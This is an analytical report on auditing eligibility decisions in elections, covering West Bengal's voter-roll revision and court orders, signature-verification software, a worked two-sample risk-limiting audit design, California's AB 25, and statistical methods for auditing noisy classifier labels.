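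On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court of India handed the undecided cases to serving and retired judges. According to Roy (2026), in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results*, the commission later argued that the judges had rejected 47 percent of the cases. That is the strongest figure in the commission's favour, because the judges did not work for the commission. But it is not the share of all flags that were correct, because the judges received only cases that registration officials had not already cleared, and those cases included people with no link to the old roll.

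Appeals could have tested the judges' decisions. If each of the 2.2 million appeals by excluded voters came from a different person, most of those removed after January appealed. People who have died don't appeal, and people who have moved away have little reason to. Kapil Sibal (2026), in *The missing votes and the politics of electoral deletion*, wrote that tribunals had restored the great majority of the names they considered. Sibal is a lawyer for the challengers, and the result may not hold for the appeals still waiting because the tribunals may have heard the clearest or most urgent cases first.

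The 19 tribunals had 3.7 million pending cases in September, according to Hindustan Times' *In Bengal, voters await their fate* (2026). At the pace of the first months, they would need more than a decade to finish. The backlog includes cases against people who had already proved their eligibility. In about 7,000 polling booths, the commission had asked to exclude every voter whom the earlier review had cleared, Hindustan Times' *In 7k WB booths, all cleared voters face EC exclusion plea* (2026) reported in November.

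### Publishing the names and the reasons

The Supreme Court relied on openness and the right to be heard, and never ordered a test of the software. In August 2025, it told the commission to publish the names of the 6.5 million people missing from Bihar's draft roll, with the reason for each omission. Its January 2026 order for West Bengal required officials to display the names of people flagged for logical discrepancies at village council offices and other public places, give them ten more days, hear them in person or through a representative, and certify receipt of documents. The commission put the names online on 24 January, according to Rediff's *EC uploads SIR logical discrepancies list on website after SC order* (2026).

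Ten days after the West Bengal order, in *R. Siva versus Election Commission of India* (2026), the Supreme Court of India said it also expected the lists to contain "the brief reason of discrepancy". The case concerned about 11.6 million notices in Tamil Nadu, but the court expected the commission to follow the same procedure in every state under revision.

Publishing the flags works as an audit because people outside the election office can compare them with what they know. A neighbour can tell that two spellings belong to one family, and a political party can collect such cases across a district. Researchers can also count who was flagged. The Sabar Institute, a research group, examined five polling booths in the Bhabanipore constituency. In one of them, Muslims made up 11 percent of the voters whom officers had marked absent, moved or dead, about 30 percent of those without a link to the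 old roll, and 72 percent of those flagged for logical discrepancies. Five booths are too few to represent a state, and the figures are harder to interpret without the share of Muslims among all the booth's voters. But the large differences between these categories within one booth suggest that the rules, the converted data or both affected Muslim voters more.

An outsider can check more when the reason for a flag is specific. A reader can learn little from "Father's name does not match" unless the list also prints both versions of the name. With both, anyone who reads Bengali and English could separate spelling variants from real conflicts and use a random sample to estimate how common each was. A published list also exposes people to suspicion before anyone has decided their cases. Like the notices after a SAVE check, it gives no evidence about ineligible voters whom the software passed.

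The court has not decided whether the category of logical discrepancies is lawful. In February it declined to hear a direct challenge (Bawa, 2026, *Supreme Court Dismisses Plea Challenging 'Logical Discrepancy' Category*). In May it upheld the Bihar revision, which had not used the new flags. It found that the commission had the power to conduct the revision and that its measures were not manifestly excessive. The commission had argued that migration, urban growth and unreported deaths had made the rolls unreliable after two decades, and that it had a duty to verify citizenship. In October the judges said they had allowed the category in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement (Jain, 2026, *'Logical Discrepancy' Category Allowed In Bengal SIR As Interim Arrangement*). They also asked how somebody who was on the old roll could have a logical discrepancy.

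### When the voter has to disprove the flag

Officials in Georgia's hand audit had to produce evidence that the machines had counted correctly, whereas voters in West Bengal had to produce evidence that the software was wrong. As with unanswered SAVE notices, a voter's failure to prove eligibility does not show that the flag was correct. One village office replied that it had probably issued a voter's birth certificate but could not confirm this because a fire had destroyed its registers. Rejecting that voter would count toward the 47 percent without showing whether the software had flagged the voter correctly.

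The share of flagged people who succeed at their hearings has the opposite weakness, because it counts an ineligible person with convincing documents as a false flag. Both rates would be more informative if the commission published them separately for each rule. If nearly everyone flagged for a spelling difference kept their registration while most people linked to a man with 200 children lost theirs, officials could drop the first rule and keep the second.

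The forms that voters must use can also hide errors. People whom booth-level officers mark as absent, moved, dead or registered twice have no appeal in the revision. Officers have told them to apply as new voters instead. If a living voter wrongly recorded as dead does so, the records show a correct deletion and a new registration rather than the office's mistake and the voter's correction of it. Petitioners in a case about Delhi's revision asked the court why such people could not use the form for a change of residence.

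Corrections also have to be made before the election. In April 2026, the court ordered the commission to restore West Bengal voters who won their appeals by 21 or 27 April, the cut-offs for the two rounds of voting. Supreme Court Observer's *SC invokes Art 142 to include voters in electoral roll* notes that the court had refused to let other appellants vote while their appeals were pending. Someone who wins an appeal later returns to the roll but has still missed the election.

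The Trinamool Congress, which had governed the state, argued that it lost 31 seats by margins smaller than the number of voters removed after review. The commission rejected this, replying that Trinamool had itself won 21 seats by less than the number of such deletions (Jain, *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss*, 2026). The reply weakens the claim that the deletions favoured one side, but it adds 21 seats to the 31 where deletions exceeded the margin. Whether any of these 52 results was wrong depends on how many of the removed people were eligible and how they would have voted. The appeals could show how many were eligible, but at an August hearing one of the judges complained, "I am not getting any statistics" (Jain).

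## Designing a risk-limiting audit for eligibility decisions

In West Bengal, the argument over 52 close seats depended partly on how many eligible voters officials had removed, which nobody knew. A random sample can put an upper limit on such a number. Officials can combine a limit on wrong rejections with one on wrong acceptances to build something close to a risk-limiting audit for eligibility decisions. The audit can confirm some correct outcomes but cannot always correct a wrong one.

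### Errors in both directions

Each wrongly accepted or rejected ballot changes the gap between two candidates by at most one vote. If the total number of these errors is smaller than the margin, the reported winner really won no matter who the affected votes were for, so auditors do not need to know how anyone voted.

Auditors draw one random sample from the accepted envelopes and another from the rejected ones, and calculate an upper bound on the number of errors in each group. If the two bounds add up to less than the margin, they confirm the outcome. If the outcome is wrong, the true number of errors is at least as large as the margin, so the auditors can confirm it only if at least one bound is too low. If they split a 5 percent risk limit equally, each bound has at most a 2.5 percent chance of being too low, so the chance of confirming a wrong outcome is at most 5 percent.

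Suppose a county received 500,000 envelopes and rejected 5,000 of them, in a contest with a margin of 2,000 votes. A single sample of 3,000 from all the envelopes would contain only about 30 rejections, so accepted and rejected envelopes need separate samples.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes | 495,000 | 5,000 |
| Sample | 3,000 | 400 |
| Errors found | 0 | 320 voters say the signature was theirs |
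| Best estimate for the group | 0 | 4,000 |
| Upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence | about 610 | about 4,200 |

If a share *p* of the acceptances were wrong, the chance that 3,000 draws missed them all would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 2.5 percent when *p* is about 0.123 percent, so the upper bound on wrong acceptances is about 610 envelopes. Of the sampled rejections, 80 percent were wrong, and the upper bound for all rejections is about 84 percent, or 4,200 envelopes. The two bounds add up to about 4,800, more than twice the margin, so the audit cannot confirm the outcome.

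A larger sample would not help. The lower bound on wrong rejections is about 3,800, so even a complete survey would almost certainly reveal more errors than the margin allows. The 80 percent figure is not extreme, since most rejections are wrong whenever few envelopes carry someone else's signature.

The failure is not evidence that the wrong candidate won. If officials wrongly rejected 4,000 ballots and made no wrong acceptances, those voters would have had to favour the loser by 3,000 to 1,000 to erase the lead. That could happen if the errors mainly affected a group that strongly favoured the loser.

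Many local contests would fail the test. The UCLA Voting Rights Project's *Improving Signature Verification and Curing Processes in California* lists 8,508 signature rejections in Orange County in the 2022 general election. In the same election, the margin for a council seat in Anaheim, one of the county's cities, was 78 votes.

### What a full check can correct

A risk-limiting audit of the count can correct a wrong outcome through a full hand count. An eligibility audit can correct wrongful rejections, because the rejected ballots are still in sealed envelopes with the voters' names on them.

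Suppose the county contacts all 5,000 rejected voters before it certifies the result. Four thousand confirm their signatures, and their ballots split evenly between the candidates, so the lead stays at 2,000. The remaining 1,000 rejections can include at most 1,000 errors. Adding the 610 possible wrong acceptances gives 1,610, which is less than the lead, so the audit now confirms the outcome. If the 4,000 ballots had favored the loser by more than 2,000 votes, the county would have corrected the result.

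No such remedy exists for accepted envelopes once workers have opened them and separated the ballots. California's election code also bars officials from rejecting a ballot for cause after opening its envelope, according to the text in the California Legislature's *California Voter ID and Election Integrity Act of 2025* (2025). If a full review found that someone other than the voter had signed 2,500 accepted envelopes, the county would know that a lead of 2,000 was unsafe, but it could not withdraw those votes. The only full remedy would be a new election, so the arrangement is not strongly software-independent.

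Jamroga and colleagues defined two error rates, the chance of confirming a wrong outcome and the chance of failing to confirm a right one. In an eligibility audit, the first is still at most 5 percent, provided the auditors recognise every error. But unlike a risk-limiting audit of the count, an eligibility audit may be unable to confirm a right outcome however long it continues. Under the principle of evidence-based elections, which Jamroga and colleagues describe, officials would then have to admit that they cannot produce convincing evidence of who won.

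Officials could reduce the problem by sampling accepted envelopes before opening them. If the sample turned up errors, staff could review the whole pile while they could still set envelopes aside. Reuters reported that a worker checks two or three signatures a minute. At that rate, one pass through 495,000 envelopes would take about 3,300 hours, or a week's work for 80 people. However, a county that holds its envelopes until the review is finished cannot report most of its votes on election night.

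Officials could also open envelopes in batches and keep the ballots from each batch together. If auditors later found three wrong acceptances in a batch of 200, they would know that the three votes were among that batch's ballots. This seldom helps, because all three could have gone to the winner unless the winner received fewer than three votes in that batch. Very small batches would help more but would start to reveal how people voted.

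### The margin needs checking too

The eligibility audit compares errors with a margin of 2,000 votes, but a risk-limiting audit of the count checks only who won, not the size of the margin. If the scanners reported a lead of 2,000 when the paper ballots showed 1,000, the count audit could still pass, and the eligibility audit would use the wrong margin.

Once the cured ballots are in, the errors could total 1,610, so the count audit must show that the lead on paper exceeds 1,610 votes. That leaves room for only 390 votes of counting error. One wrong cast vote record can overstate the lead by two votes, so 195 wrong records among 499,000 would be enough to use up that room. To rule that out at a 5 percent risk limit, a ballot comparison audit needs to sample about 7,700 ballots and find no errors, compared with about 1,500 if it only has to show that the right candidate won. The risks of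 the eligibility and count audits also add up, so running each at 5 percent gives a combined risk of up to 10 percent.

### Nobody can look up who signed

The figure of 610 assumes that auditors recognise every wrong acceptance they draw. If they recognised only three in ten, a clean sample of 3,000 could not rule out about 2,030 wrong acceptances, more than the whole margin. False alarms cause the opposite trouble:

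| Accepted envelopes that auditors doubt, out of 3,000 | Upper bound on wrong acceptances |
|---|---|
| 0 | 610 |
| 1 | 920 |
| 3 | 1,450 |
| 5 | 1,920 |
| 69 | 14,400 |

The last row uses 2.3 percent, the rate at which reviewers in Washington State doubted accepted signatures in the raw sample. Reviewers that strict would make the audit fail even if every signature in the county were genuine.

Auditors could instead telephone the 3,000 voters and ask whether they returned a ballot. Suppose 1,200 answer and all say yes. If the people who did not answer are like those who did, the bound is about 1,520 wrong acceptances. But an impostor is more likely to use the ballot of someone who has moved away or died, and those people do not answer. If auditors assumed the worst about everyone who did not answer, they could not bound the errors.

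Independent reviewers are also hard to find. Reviewers trained like the county's staff will tend to repeat the staff's mistakes, and differently trained reviewers will disagree with the staff for reasons unrelated to who signed.

Deadlines also limit the audit. A new California law gives voters until the 22nd day after a statewide election to cure a signature, according to a bill summary from the California Assembly Elections Committee (2025). Counties had 30 days to certify their results when legislators debated the change. If that deadline still applies, counties would have about a week to audit the final set of rejections.

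Some researchers propose replacing the handwritten signature with evidence that auditors can check exactly. *Physical Cryptographic Signatures for Absentee Ballots* (2018) suggests a printed code, so that software would only have to read characters and not judge the shape of handwriting. *MERGE* (2024) describes a system for voting in person at remote locations, in which a digital signature on a sticker ties each envelope to a public record. Auditors use their own devices to check that the pile of rejected envelopes contains every envelope with an invalid signature and no others, which nobody can do with handwritten signatures.

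These designs move the difficulty to an earlier step. A valid code proves only that somebody had it, and a spouse can use the code as easily as sign for the voter. An office must also give each code to the right person, which is itself an eligibility decision. *Publicly auditable privacy-preserving electoral rolls* (2024) proposes to check that step by comparing photographs taken at registration and at the polling place, decrypting only a few randomly chosen entries so that the rest stay private. This requires a photograph of each voter at the time of voting, which a mailed ballot does not provide.

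### Voters who were removed

The same design works less well for voter rolls. Wrongly keeping someone on the roll matters only if someone casts a ballot under that name, so auditors can investigate these errors by sampling the people who voted. Wrongly removing someone loses a vote only if that person would have voted. To investigate these errors, auditors have to sample the people who were removed, many of whom have moved and are hard to trace.

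Suppose a state removed 20,000 people and auditors traced a sample of 400. If 36 of them were still eligible, a rate close to the 9 percent estimated for Wisconsin's 2017 list, the upper bound on wrong removals at 97.5 percent confidence would be about 2,450, which alone would exceed a margin of 2,000.

Unlike the voters behind the 5,000 rejected envelopes, these people left no ballots to open, except for those who went to the polls and cast provisional ballots, which can still be counted. Auditors cannot observe who would have voted, so they have to assume that every wrongly removed person would have. The bound is therefore too high by an unknown amount. The remedy is to draw the sample before the election, when officials can still restore registrations.

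### Software that changes after the test

The two-sample design requires no assumptions about the software because it measures decisions from the election in question. It therefore works equally well for a learned model, a fixed rule or human clerks. A test done in advance is valid only for the version, threshold and images tested.

Those conditions vary by county and as products change. Reuters found in 2020 that signature software approved about 20 percent of signatures in Denver, 40 percent in Douglas County and 50 percent in Larimer County, all in Colorado. Parascript's brochure *SignatureXpert* (2020) advertised the software's 8.94 percent error rate from a competition ten years earlier. Parascript (2022) then released a new product, SignatureXpert.AI, and the old figure does not indicate the new product's accuracy.

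Changing the software or its threshold during an election can also mislead an audit. If a county lowers its threshold in the last week, a sample drawn earlier does not represent the later envelopes. Officials can prevent this by recording the software version, threshold and score for every envelope and sampling again after any change. They can also run a few thousand old envelopes through both versions and look at each signature on which they disagree. Outsiders can often tell from the new wording of a fixed matching rule which records it will affect, but a new version of a learned model may change decisions in ways that even the vendor cannot list in advance. Rerunning the envelopes is then the only practical way to find out what changed.

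### Errors that leave the winner unchanged

In a contest with a margin of 100,000 votes, the example county would pass the audit because 4,800 possible errors could not change the result. It would pass even if all 5,000 rejected ballots came from one town and every rejection was wrong. An audit that checks only the outcome cannot protect those voters, because their votes would not have changed the winner.

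Herndon and colleagues argue that uneven rejection of ballots may violate the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause and the Voting Rights Act, regardless of who won. They also note that only 133 votes decided Washington's 2004 election for governor, so an error too small to change the result in one year may change it in another.

To find such errors, auditors have to estimate the wrongful rejection rate separately for each group, with enough cases from each. A sample of 400 rejected ballots might include only 20 from voters aged 18 to 21. If 16 of those voters confirmed their signatures, the true share for that age group could be from about 56 to 94 percent. The UCLA Voting Rights Project wants every California county to report rejection and cure rates by race and ethnicity after each election. Counties could publish those figures without a special sample. The figures would show where the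 gaps are but not what causes them.

### California's AB 25

In 2025, California considered Assembly Bill 25, by the Republican Carl DeMaio, which would have required the State Auditor to review random samples of each county's signature comparisons and report within 90 days of every election. A county with an error rate of 5 percent or more would have had to write a plan to fix the problem. The Auditor would also have sampled the voter rolls from time to time. If fewer than 98 percent of the people on a county's roll were qualified, the county could not have mailed a ballot to every voter at the next statewide election.

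The bill's strengths were that it gave the work to an office outside the counties, relied on random samples, and covered both accepted and rejected signatures. It also called for checking whether the comparison had complied with state law, which reviewers can judge from the envelope. That law presumes that the signature is the voter's and allows a rejection only if two more officials each find beyond a reasonable doubt that it differs in several obvious ways. But an official can follow these rules and still accept an envelope that somebody other than the voter signed.

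The 5 percent trigger is too loose to protect an outcome. In the example county, 5 percent of all comparisons is 25,000 envelopes, over 12 times the margin. If the county had wrongly rejected all 5,000 ballots and made no other mistake, its error rate would have been 1 percent, and it would not have had to write a plan. The report could also have arrived two months after certification. The roll test is also too loose, since it would have allowed 10,000 unqualified people on a roll of 500,000. It looked only at people still on the roll, so it could not have found anyone removed by mistake.

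The California Assembly Elections Committee's staff analysis, *AB 25 (DeMaio)* (2025), also objected that the bill set no sample size and did not say how the Auditor would decide whether a person was a qualified voter. The staff doubted that auditors would reach the same decisions about signatures as trained election officials. Legislators could have fixed some of these problems by amending the bill, for example to require separate samples of accepted and rejected envelopes, with sample sizes tied to the margin.

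The audits were a small part of a bill that mostly concerned proof of citizenship and voter identification. Reform California, which supported the bill, said in *CA Democrats vote to kill voter ID law* that it would restore election integrity. The League of Women Voters of California replied that existing safeguards worked and that the bill would lead officials to reject valid ballots. The bill failed in committee on 9 April 2025 (CalMatters, *AB 25*, 2025).

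DeMaio then turned to a ballot initiative (Los Angeles Times, *California lawmaker announces ballot initiative campaign after voter ID bill fails*, 2025). The measure would have had the State Auditor report in every odd-numbered year on how well the state and counties complied with it (Legislative Analyst's Office, *Proposition 39*, 2026). CBS News (2026) projected that Californians rejected it in November 2026.

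Both measures would also have required voters to write the last four digits of an identity document number on the envelope. These would be much easier to audit than handwriting, because anybody with the record can see whether they match. But a match shows only that the signer knew the number, and voters make mistakes with the digits. The committee's staff cited reports that a similar law in Texas had raised the share of rejected mail ballots from below 1 percent in the 2020 general election to more than 12 percent in the 2022 primary.

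### A public test of signature vendors

The UCLA Voting Rights Project also asks California to commission NIST to test signature software for accuracy and bias. The case for a test is that counties have very little other evidence about how the software performs. VentureBeat reported that benchmarks of the software in use are hard to find. According to Parascript (2010), the 8.94 percent error rate in its brochure came from a 2010 competition on signatures chosen to resemble forensic casework, in which the best competitor had an error rate of 16.42 percent. Checking voters' envelopes is a different problem because most of the signatures are genuine and many of the reference images are poor.

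A test of signature-matching systems could be modeled on NIST's test of 34 fingerprint-matching systems from 18 companies, which used prints from government files. It would need signatures from known writers of different ages and backgrounds, as well as imitations. Testers could publish false acceptance and false rejection rates at every threshold and for each group of voters, and could give the same samples to human reviewers. A NIST-led group has called for more research to estimate error rates in forensic handwriting examination.

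A vendor test cannot replace an audit. Suppose a test established that a program accepts 9 percent of signatures written by someone other than the voter. The program would wrongly accept about 9 envelopes if 100 in an election had the wrong signer, and about 900 if 10,000 did. Nobody knows how many envelopes have the wrong signer, so the test cannot establish an upper limit on wrong acceptances. Rivest's maxim about verifying the results and not the system applies here too. The test would still be useful for choosing a threshold and for finding a program that treats one group of voters worse than another.

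### Compliance audits of eligibility

A less ambitious proposal is to check whether officials followed their procedures. In February 2026 the EAC published draft national standards for election audits and invited comments until 27 April (U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Request for Comment* (2026)). The voluntary standards include an "eligibility audit", defined as a process to verify that "the ballots that were ...".

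America First Legal's *EAC Comment* (2026), from a conservative legal group, supports the draft but objects that the draft gives no method for auditing signatures or citizenship. It asks counties to report missing signatures separately from mismatches and to record how many voters cured each kind of problem. Where counties use software, it recommends that they review any available false-positive and false-negative rates. It also recommends that they recheck a random sample of reviewers' decisions.

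These steps take little effort, and most would have improved the evidence from the counties that have used signature software. Separate figures for missing signatures, for example, would make cure rates much easier to interpret. But rechecking a sample of decisions tests only whether reviewers are consistent, not whether they are right.

The EAC's definition has a larger gap, because it covers only ballots that were counted. *Election Auditing* (Alvarez, Atkeson and colleagues, 2023) likewise describes audits as providing evidence that only eligible voters took part. An audit built on either wording would look for wrong acceptances and ignore wrong rejections, which are by far the larger error in the example. A county could pass such an audit by rejecting every doubtful envelope.

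To check citizenship, America First Legal suggests comparing voter rolls with federal databases, which would repeat the SAVE check instead of testing it against outside evidence.

### Statistical audits of classifiers

Machine learning researchers have a related problem, because they often have large sets of labels, some of them wrong, and experts can check only a few. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that works much like a risk-limiting audit and applies it to 33,403 records of wildlife in Kenya, where landowners may be paid according to the number and variety of species.

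The method sorts the records into groups, for example by species and camera station, and predicts the error rate in each from the checks made so far. It draws more often from groups that are large and uncertain, then weights the results to compensate. For every possible value of the overall error rate, it keeps two running numbers, like the gambler's money in a ballot-polling audit. It rules a value out when either number reaches a limit, which is 40 if the accepted chance of error is 5 percent. The guarantee holds whenever the experts stop, even if the predictions were poor.

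The method needed a median of 603 expert checks to estimate the error rate within 2 percentage points at 95.5 percent confidence, while an earlier method with the same kind of guarantee needed 4,021. It could reduce the work of auditing rejected envelopes. For 5,000 rejections, a margin of 2 percentage points is only 100 ballots, and wrong rejections probably cluster by age, county and reviewer, all of which officials know in advance.

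The method would help much less with accepted envelopes. Two percentage points of the 495,000 accepted envelopes is 9,900, almost five times the margin. Getting a precise enough estimate would take thousands of checks, and the method saves fewer checks when nobody knows where the errors are. If auditors rarely sample a group that looks safe, one error found there has a large effect on the estimate. Lin and colleagues also treat the expert's label as the truth, which is reasonable for a photograph of a zebra but not for a signature.

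Other work deals with checkers who make mistakes. If reviewers catch a share *s* of wrong signatures and falsely doubt a share *f* of genuine ones, a standard correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, gives the true error rate as

(share doubted − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*).

Suppose reviewers doubt 3 of the 3,000 accepted envelopes and catch three in ten wrong signatures. The estimate then depends almost entirely on *f*:

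| Genuine signatures that reviewers doubt | Estimated wrong acceptances among 495,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,650 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 830 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 |

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about online posts that break a platform's rules. When violations are rare, the false alarm rate dominates the estimate of how common they are, and measuring that rate takes many cases known to be legitimate. To show with 95 percent confidence that reviewers doubt fewer than 1 in 2,000 genuine signatures, a state would need them to review about 6,000 signatures known to be genuine without a single false alarm.

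The correction also relies on assumptions that probably don't hold for signatures. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares several ways to use a small set of human labels to correct for the errors of an AI model that grades other models' answers. In its simulations, the grader has the same error rates on every item. But signature reviewers are likely to catch a careless imitation more often than a skilled one, and to doubt young voters' signatures more often than old voters'.

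*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) offers a correction for unreliable human labels that works if the human error rates are known and the human and the software err independently. Signature checks probably don't meet the second condition, because the human and the software are both likely to accept a good forgery and reject an unsteady genuine signature.

A checker's results are even harder to interpret when it finds nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI model checked the work of automated customer-service agents and reported no faults in a batch where people confirmed 23. The correction then gives zero or less, because there are no reported faults to adjust. A daily audit of Nevada's signature machines that finds no errors has the same weakness.

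*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) examines a trained image classifier to estimate how many of its training labels were wrong, without using any verified labels. Its estimates average 74 percent of the true rate, which makes them useful as a cautious minimum, but an election audit needs a maximum. The method also flagged 1.0 percent of the examples in a standard image collection with clean labels. At that rate, it would raise 4,950 false alarms among the county's accepted envelopes.
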